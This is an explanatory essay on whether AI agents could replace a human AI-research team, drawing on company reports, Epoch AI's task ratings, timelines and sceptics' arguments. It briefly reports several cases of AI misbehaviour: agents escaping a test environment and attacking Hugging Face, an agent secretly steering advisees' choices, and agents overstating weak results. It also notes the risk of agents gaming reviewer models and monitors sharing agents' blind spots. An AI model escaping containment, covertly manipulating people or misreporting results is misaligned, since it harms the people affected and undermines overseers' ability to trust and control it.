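# Whether AI systems can replace a team of human researchers

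## What replacing a research team would mean

Several AI companies are building systems to do scientific research with little or no human direction, starting with research on AI itself. These systems are built around agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. Agents already write most of the code at some of these companies. Taking over all the work of a human research team would be a much larger step, and experts disagree about how many years away it is. Most of the evidence comes from AI research, where companies use and test agents most, and the rest comes from mathematics and laboratory science.

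In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define AI research and development (AI R&D) as developing and improving AI systems, including research on their safety and security. They argue that automating AI R&D could bring the benefits of AI sooner, but could also hasten dangerous capabilities and make the work harder for people to oversee. Much of the concern is about recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term in its essay *When AI builds itself* for the end point of that process, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. Anthropic writes that no system has reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

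### One project and its parts

Suppose that five people at an AI company spend six months on a new method of post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text, meant to make it more capable or better behaved. They want a model to notice its own mistakes when it writes long programs. Over the six months they do roughly the following:

- They read what others have tried, argue about which of several ideas deserves half a year, and bid for a share of the company's computing power.
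- They turn the idea into a plan. It states what they will change in the training, what they will compare it with, and which result would count against them.
- They write the training code, collect thousands of programs with known mistakes, and build a test of whether the model catches them.
- They launch dozens of small training runs and later a few large ones, watch them for faults and restart the ones that crash.
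- They study the results and try to find out whether an improvement is real or comes from a bug or a lucky run.
- They write up the work and persuade the people in charge of the company's main model to adopt the method.

In practice the order is messier, since a bad result in the second month makes the team revise the plan. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar process among the company's own researchers. They design an improvement, write evaluations, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. OpenAI adds that a failure at any one step can delay all the others.

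Some parts of the project are scored tasks, meaning that a program can grade the result automatically. Making a training run finish sooner is one, because timing the run and testing quality are enough to tell whether the attempt worked. The project's central question is whether the method teaches the model to find mistakes or only to write as though it had looked for them. This is an open-ended research question with no automatic score, so the researchers must also decide what would count as an answer.

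### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

The six items in the list above match the categories in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The categories are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. It is too coarse for AI research. Its closest entry begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

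Epoch AI therefore broke its six categories into more than sixty narrower tasks. "Run", for instance, has three parts: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that delivers a model to its users reliable. The group split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI does them. For each task its staff then rated how far current AI automates it:

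| Rating | Role of AI | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
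| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that a list drawn from human work could mislead. For example, future systems might not need to write summary memos for one another, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research.

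Other organisations have since measured their own work with this list or a similar one, and they report the highest figures for running and monitoring experiments. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks in different categories of Epoch AI's list. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The 25% figure fits that expectation badly, since writing such code is engineering.

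AI was rated low on designing new methods in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model for mathematics and search. Nine main contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale of their own. They settled on level 4 for running and monitoring experiments and for deployment. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms got level 2, where people specify the procedure and AI carries it out, and no contributor rated either above level 3. The sample is small, and the contributors were judging their own project. Still, a new training method is a learning algorithm, so the core of the five-person project falls in the lowest-rated category.

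People also still make most of the decisions about what to work on. When OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents produced, high-level planning made up a minimal share in both January and August 2026. That measure probably understates any part agents play in planning, because a decision that commits five people for six months may take one paragraph to write down.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own research and development. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, but no part that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records,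 Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. Claude was therefore used to judge its own share of the work, which is a reason to give the trend more weight than the exact percentage.

An average like this can also hide whether AI leads every task in a line of research, which matters most for replacing a team. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may stay slightly involved in most work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. It proposes that companies report such lines separately. Conversely, agents could lead a quarter of all tasks without leading every task in any project.

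### Four levels of substitution

"AI replacing researchers" may mean that AI helps a researcher, does a delegated task, carries out a whole project, or runs a research programme. Anthropic describes a similar progression in the careers of its staff. Its newest employees fix problems that someone else has reported, such as a broken button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter.

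Help is the most familiar level. One of the five researchers asks an agent to explain an error message or draft a function, then checks the result. This corresponds to ratings of 1 to 3 on Epoch AI's scale. It may let four people do the work of five, but a person still makes or approves every decision.

In a delegated task, the researcher describes a result, such as a working test set or a comparison of three training settings, and the agent produces it. A person still chooses the task and judges the outcome. In practice, the line between delegation and help is blurred. OpenAI found that in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human corrected or redirected the agent at least once.

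To carry a whole project, a system would have to start with the goal of making the model notice its mistakes and a budget of computing time, and produce a method and sound evidence for it. It would make every choice in between, including whether to give up on a favourite idea. Reliability on single tasks does not guarantee that it could do this. If a project had sixty steps and an agent had an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it would get all sixty right in about 5% of projects. With a 99% chance per step, it would do so in about 55%. Real projects don't require every step to be right the first time, because a researcher who notices a mistake can go back and repair it, so an agent's success depends heavily on whether it notices its mistakes.

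The same project shows why the last share of human work matters so much. Five people working for six months put in about 650 working days. If agents did 90% of that, people would still have to work 65 days, and if agents did 99%, people would have to work six or seven. Pistillo and colleagues rely on this reasoning, which is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Once most of a process is automated, the remaining human steps determine its speed, and automating each further step saves proportionally more time. They quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

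Running a research programme means choosing the projects. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to study mistakes in long programs or the cost of training, divide people and computing power among several efforts, and stop the ones that disappoint. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting, which is choosing questions and experiments, from authorisation, which is approving steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. A company could let agents set the direction while its executives kept the right to authorise. The research programme would then be automated but unable to spend freely. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work. They also cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful thing left for a human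 to do was set the direction. Those agents came close to carrying a whole project, but they were not running a programme.

### Why a team is harder to replace than one member

A system that could replace any one of the five researchers might still be unable to replace all five at once. If it replaced only one, the other four would set its tasks, question its results and remember what the group had already tried. A system that replaced the whole team would have to do all of this itself.

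Dividing the labour among many workers may be the easiest part of replacing a team. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, around the clock, given enough computing power. But someone or something must still split the work into pieces that fit back together. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small language model, the kind of task found in benchmarks, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear measure of success.

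Criticism within the group is harder to reproduce by adding copies of a model. A colleague with different training and no attachment to the idea may see at once that the test set has leaked into the training data. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI systems that monitor agents can share the agents' blind spots, so a second copy of the same model may well miss what the first one missed. Five copies may therefore provide much less checking than five people, although a group of different models would presumably do better.

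Members of a research team also remember why they dropped a variant months earlier, and know whom to ask about a failing machine. For agents, this kind of memory depends largely on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and lets it run as an agent. *ZGCM-1* attributes its agents' ability to work with little human intervention to shared context, reusable skills and integrated tools. Agents are already taking over part of this role among human colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

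Human and automated teams also differ in who is responsible for errors. If the method turns out not to work, five people have to withdraw the claim and explain themselves, and knowing this makes them careful beforehand. With an automated team, the responsibility passes to whoever approves its output, and that person may not be exercising much judgement. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people it advised chose that option 86% of the time. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who no longer do the work by hand could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

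The companies have not always drawn this distinction in their own tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. Part of the evidence was a survey asking staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold or tools. A drop-in replacement for a junior researcher would still work in a team of people, so even a clear yes would not have shown whether the model could replace the team.

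### The milestones companies use

In September 2026, by its own measurements, OpenAI reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version has one level for accelerating machine-learning (ML) research and one for automating it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company has announced that it may soon meet this threshold.

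| Company | Milestone | Definition | Closest level of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", among them some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days | Delegated task |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, so that one improvement can lead to the next | Whole project, possibly a programme |
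| Google DeepMind | ML R&D acceleration, level 1 | Has sped up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | None: measures pace |
| Google DeepMind | ML R&D automation, level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google research team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost | Whole project, for any such team |
| Anthropic | Dramatically accelerated progress | AI doubles the pace of progress | None: measures pace |

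Only Google DeepMind's automation level refers to replacing a team. To reach it, a model must be able to replace any such team at Google, including the best, without costing much more than the people. OpenAI's wording for the automated AI researcher is less specific. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which would put it near the level of a research programme, but OpenAI's own sentence mentions only work under human supervision.

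The two milestones that measure pace could arrive before or after a system that can replace a team. A company might double its speed with agents that only do delegated tasks, while keeping all its researchers. It might also automate whole teams but speed up only a little, if the new teams had to wait for the same chips. Pace is hard for outsiders to check because they have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. METR attempted such an estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to the company's internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

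## The view that automated researchers are about two years away

Two of the most specific short timetables come from within the companies that build the systems. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the essay "Automating AI Research", published in May 2026 as *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. That is a more ambitious milestone than OpenAI's. As of December 2026, the two dates are fifteen months and about two years away.

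### OpenAI's roadmap

OpenAI was talking about the project before it set a date. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a September 2025 interview with the investment firm a16z, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed an automated researcher that could generate new ideas (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI (2025) announced its dates a month later, in a livestream on 28 October. Pachocki said that by September 2026 the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" that would speed up its researchers by using a large amount of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the dates might be totally wrong and said the company had set goals and "missed them miserably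 before".

Pachocki based the plan on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. He estimated that models at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and he expected it to keep growing quickly, partly because a model can use more computing power to think about a problem before answering. He argued that it would be reasonable to use entire data centres for a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough.

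The livestream left the word "intern" vague, but in March 2026 Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that he meant a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days (*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, 2026). In a podcast interview that spring, he said that an intern differs from an automated researcher in how long it can work alone and how precisely someone has to specify the task (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed if told simply to "go solve alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

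In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal. Its definition matched the one Pachocki had given six months earlier, so the company did not switch to an easier one at the last moment. But OpenAI did its own measuring, and its announcement gives no required success rate. Meeting the goal on time is some evidence that the company can forecast its own progress a year ahead. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because an intern is given well-defined tasks and an automated researcher would have to work without them.

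OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but softened the goal. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with the company's researchers. The September announcement describes a system that works under human supervision. If agents did half of OpenAI's research alongside its staff in March 2028, the company would meet the June goal but probably miss the one from the livestream.

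### The case from Anthropic and Clark

Clark argues from published papers and products, not from Anthropic's internal data. He concedes that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them:

| Test | The agent's task | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real faults in open-source software | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
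| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun the code behind a published paper and report its results | About 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete offline in 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times as fast (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

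Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they post-train small open models. The best ones, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25% to 28%, while the versions that human researchers trained scored 51%. All of these are scored tasks that someone other than the agents chose. Clark accepts this limitation. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. That is why he puts the chance for the end of 2027 at only 30%. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected the trend to speed up, if anything.

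*When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro for Anthropic in June 2026, adds evidence from inside the company. In engineering, Anthropic's staff now supply a goal and Claude works out the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

In the essay, Anthropic calls setting direction a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and imagines people spending most of their time on it while Claude handles the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported this as humans being responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's point that people set the direction.

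The essay does not explain where the fraction comes from, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's measurements from August 2026. In those measurements, roughly two-thirds of the work was at the "collaborates" level of Epoch AI's scale, where a human still makes the decisions.

Anthropic's published position is more cautious than its co-founder's forecast. The company gives no date for full recursive self-improvement, though it considers a system that builds its own successors plausible if the trends continue. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall and expects AI to do most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results.

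### Four premises

Neither company sets out its case as a formal argument, but the essays and interviews rely on four premises:

1. Research breaks down into tasks that agents can do.
2. The length of task that agents can finish is growing exponentially.
3. Agents can learn research judgement, or make up for its absence by trying many more ideas.
4. Each better model speeds up work on the next one.

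The claim about speeding up mostly affects the date. If it is false, agents might still learn to carry out whole projects, but progress towards that point would not accelerate. The claim about judgement matters more to whether agents could replace a team, because if it is false, people would still direct the work, however much of it agents did.

### Research breaks down into tasks

Clark bases the first premise mainly on how AI has advanced so far. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer design behind today's leading models, come years apart. In between, people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Many of these jobs, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours. Both essays quote Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argue that AI is taking over the perspiration.

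OpenAI offered an example in the summer of 2026. One of its researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rather vague prompt, and the model found training settings, picked the chips and ran the post-training of a smaller model, Luna. OpenAI's Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on this, The Decoder reported. Her colleague Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the training, but it did not have to devise a training method. Liu thought the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, which is a substantial saving.

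The example points to the main objection, which is that an agent may be able to do every task a project needs but unable to decide what those tasks are or change them when a result is surprising. Shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result, test this ability most directly. Trials that give one problem to many agents also provide some evidence, because the agents have to split up the work and put it back together.

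### The length of task is growing exponentially

According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, where it previously doubled every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in early 2026. Anthropic expects that in 2027 models could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

A rough calculation shows why 2028 looks plausible to people who trust this trend. If the horizon was twelve hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, six doublings will bring it to 12 × 2⁶ = 768 hours by March 2028, which is more than four months of full-time work for one person. The five-person post-training project would take about 650 working days, or 5,200 hours, which the horizon would reach in early 2029. If the doubling time were seven months, the horizon would be only about 130 hours in March 2028 and would not reach 5,200 hours until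 2031. So the case for 2028 depends heavily on the faster, more recent trend continuing.

These horizons are also for a 50% success rate, though Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80%. The company acknowledges that the curve may flatten but says it has seen no sign of this yet. The more serious problem is that the figures come from software tasks, and research projects differ from those in more than length. In the first month of a research project, nobody may know what a finished result would look like. METR, which makes the measurements, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours and was near the limit of what its tests could measure. The argument depends on the trend holding for tasks many times longer than that. Comparing agents' results on scored tasks with their results on less tidy work gives some idea of whether it will.

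### Agents can learn judgement or do without it

Anthropic tested the research judgement of several Claude models on 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that AI is bad at for a while and then learns, as it learned to explain jokes.

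Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but the test does not show that they choose better than researchers in general. It also covers only the next step in an investigation already under way, so it provides little evidence about how well the models would choose which investigation to start.

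Pachocki has a more general reason for optimism. In the podcast interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he said that even a mathematics problem with a clear answer becomes open-ended if it takes a year, because it isn't clear what to do on the first day. Learning to do long tasks would then be much the same problem as learning to do vague ones, and he said OpenAI had seen encouraging signs in training models for vaguer tasks. But if long tasks are as hard to grade as vague ones, the length of tasks that models can do may start to grow more slowly just as it reaches months. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* in September that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

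Agents may also need less judgement if they can test a lot of bad ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

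However, people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Trying many ideas works well when a program can identify the best one with little computation. Open-ended research questions have no such score, and testing an idea on a leading model can take a great deal of computing power. Experiments in which agents try to invent a new training method, and are then checked on how truthfully they report the outcome, show how far agents can get by trial and error.

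### Each better model speeds up the next

Pachocki said in the spring of 2026 that the quality of OpenAI's current models was starting to help determine how fast its research moved. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, the pace of progress will be determined by AI research that AI does itself. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic also says that progress could compound even if Claude never develops good taste, because each researcher would be directing far more work than before.

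Because of Amdahl's law, producing four times as much does not make research four times as fast. If a 100-day project spends half its time waiting for training runs, making everything else four times faster cuts the total to 62.5 days, a speed-up of 1.6 times. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI also doubts that the overall pace of research will keep up with its measures of agent activity, and says computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

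Whether the gains compound also depends on whether each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The evidence includes estimates of how many times faster research inside companies progresses than in an earlier period (the acceleration factor), and economists' work on how far research labour can replace computing power.

### Concessions and conditions

People who expect automated researchers soon do not claim to have them now. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It uses agents heavily, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in March that he would not yet let one "take the reins and design the whole thing".

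Clark wrote in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. One of his most hopeful examples was a modest result from a Gemini-based system, which tried about 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced 13 solutions. The mathematicians involved found one of them mildly interesting. AI's results in mathematics later in 2026 were much stronger, and they are direct evidence about how much creativity AI still lacks.

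If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark thinks this will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI, which people will have to invent a way around. But a shortage of chips or electricity could also cause a delay, even if the models have no such deficiency. Anthropic's own essay lists both shortages among the things that could slow progress.

A company might also choose to slow down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that internal results, which he does not describe, give him a "strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. But he expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed responsibly for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns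 will become common. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI has already paused some training. After its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Pachocki also argues that companies need smarter models quickly to defend against other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that this argument is in tension with his call to slow down. A long slowdown could make OpenAI miss March 2028 even if all four premises are true.

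## The view that research judgement is missing and may take much longer

Most current sceptics accept that agents can do much of the engineering in AI research, but doubt that agents will soon have research judgement. This is the skill of choosing questions, designing informative experiments, and knowing when to abandon a line of work or when a result is good enough.

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent, superintelligent beings. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said this framework would hold unless something like recursive self-improvement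 broke the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but expects AI to amplify researchers' work, and he advised his audience to develop their taste and judgement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents did all the engineering for two research questions but wrote papers that experts rejected. One round of tests on two questions can show a gap but not that it is growing. The tests also used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are older than the best models of December 2026.

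Other sceptics took part in a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group there expected progress to level off while AI still fell short of people in at least some key areas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that AI tools are already transforming research jobs, but that self-improvement won't lead to a sudden take-off.

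### What AI researchers expected in 2024

All eight AI researchers and engineers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two thought that by 2029 agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% optimistic.

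| Activity | Expectation in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experimental code | Easier to automate | Agents did all the engineering for two research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks without help (OpenAI) |
| Making systems more efficient | Unclear | Claude Mythos Preview made training code 52 times as fast (Anthropic) |
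| Planning the next experiment | Unclear | Mythos Preview often improved on researchers' weak choices, but models seldom improved on strong ones (Anthropic) |
| Setting a research direction | Harder | Planning made up a minimal share of agents' written output (OpenAI) |
| Interpreting results | Harder | Agents presented weak negative results as real findings (Kirgis and colleagues) |

The interviewees were mostly right about the order, but all except the two optimists seem to have been too cautious about the speed. About two years into the five-year period, agents could already do much of what the optimists had forecast. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic also suggests a larger gain than the pessimists allowed for. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously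 would have in two, with 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI assistance. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and benchmark scores are not the same as a researcher's productivity.

Efficiency work advanced faster than the doubtful interviewees expected. Making code faster is difficult for people, but a program can easily measure the improvement. How easily a program can score a task may therefore predict automation better than how hard people find it.

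Planning and hypothesis creation have changed least. Six of the eight interviewees stressed that these activities were extremely important, but their accounts suggested that they took little time compared with engineering. One explained that a poorly chosen topic harms the rest of the project. An agent could therefore do most of the work that fills a researcher's hours without making the choices that determine how valuable that work is.

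Owen also asked about obstacles to automation. Two interviewees named deep reasoning and two named novelty, and none of them expected substantial improvement on these within five years. Of the four who named reliability, two expected substantial improvement in that time. With so few people, these answers are better evidence of which obstacles researchers worried about than of how long those obstacles will last.

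### A biased sample of research

Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade, so they tend to leave out what Toner and colleagues call "messy" tasks, which have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, or lack a clear measure of success. Reinforcement learning also works most easily on gradable tasks, because it needs a score to use as the reward. Agents therefore train on the same kinds of task they are tested on, and high scores may be weak evidence that they can do the rest of research.

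In the five-person post-training project, for example, a program can check whether the training code runs, how fast it runs and how many planted mistakes the model catches. Suppose such tasks take up 70% of the hours, and agents succeed at 90% of them but at only 20% of everything else. A benchmark made up of the tasks a program can check would show a 90% success rate, while the rate across all the hours would be 69%. Many of the failures would also be in decisions that affect the whole project, such as whether to give up on an idea.

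METR's RE-Bench tests AI systems on self-contained research problems with results that are easy to check. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR saw "a big gap" between doing well on RE-Bench and automating AI research.

One reply is that benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that most benchmarks favour small budgets and short tasks. An agent given a week and thousands of dollars might do things it can't do in an hour. A biased sample of tasks makes the scores poor evidence about judgement, but only tests of open-ended work can show that agents lack it.

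Another reply is that a company might improve its models a great deal by having agents work only on tasks it can score. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect quick progress wherever success can be clearly measured, as in making existing systems faster. They doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement, but concede that such improvement may not require open-ended research.

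AI's mathematical results from late 2026 make it harder to argue that models cannot produce new ideas. They are weaker evidence against the argument about biased samples, because a program can check a finished proof.

### Rare, late and ambiguous feedback

In the six months that the five-person project lasts, a model in reinforcement learning could attempt about 26,000 ten-minute coding problems one after another and get a clear pass or fail on each. The project produces one outcome, which depends on hundreds of earlier choices, luck and the team's computing power. Even a good outcome doesn't show that the team picked the best idea, because nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

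Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for a score. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If the conference had repeated the process, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. Small experiments don't always show whether an idea is good either. One of Owen's interviewees said that some new training methods work only at very large scale. An agent would need an expensive run to test such a method.

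People who expect agents to learn judgement can reply that training doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. A reviewer model could score a project's plan in the first week and a draft in the third month. Toner and colleagues report that AI companies already use models as judges at massive scale, for instance to filter training data and to grade solutions. Forecasting could provide another signal. For every finished experiment, including each completed training run, a company could show a model the design, hide the result, ask for a prediction and have a program score the answer.

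AI companies are well placed to try this. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research pointed out in Transformer's article that they produce much of the relevant data themselves, mainly examples of how people do AI research. Recorded sessions like those Anthropic used to test Claude's choice of next step could also serve as training material. Claude models have improved on that test, which suggests that they are already learning some judgement about what to do next.

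In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later found, so models can already recognise some bad research. The agents received this criticism through dozens of rounds of revision, but mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They weren't being trained on the criticism, however. Such training might teach them to respond better, but it might also teach them to write papers that the reviewer model rates more highly without doing better research.

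A model that predicts experimental results well can choose sensibly among experiments that someone has already proposed, but it would still need to learn which questions deserve six months of work. A record of past experiments contains far fewer examples of that decision than of experimental results.

### Experience that does not accumulate

The five-person team learns things as it works, such as which data are unreliable and what kind of evidence its managers find convincing. According to Toner and colleagues, AI systems do not build up information and skills over time as people do, and can use only what was in their training data or what someone supplies for the task.

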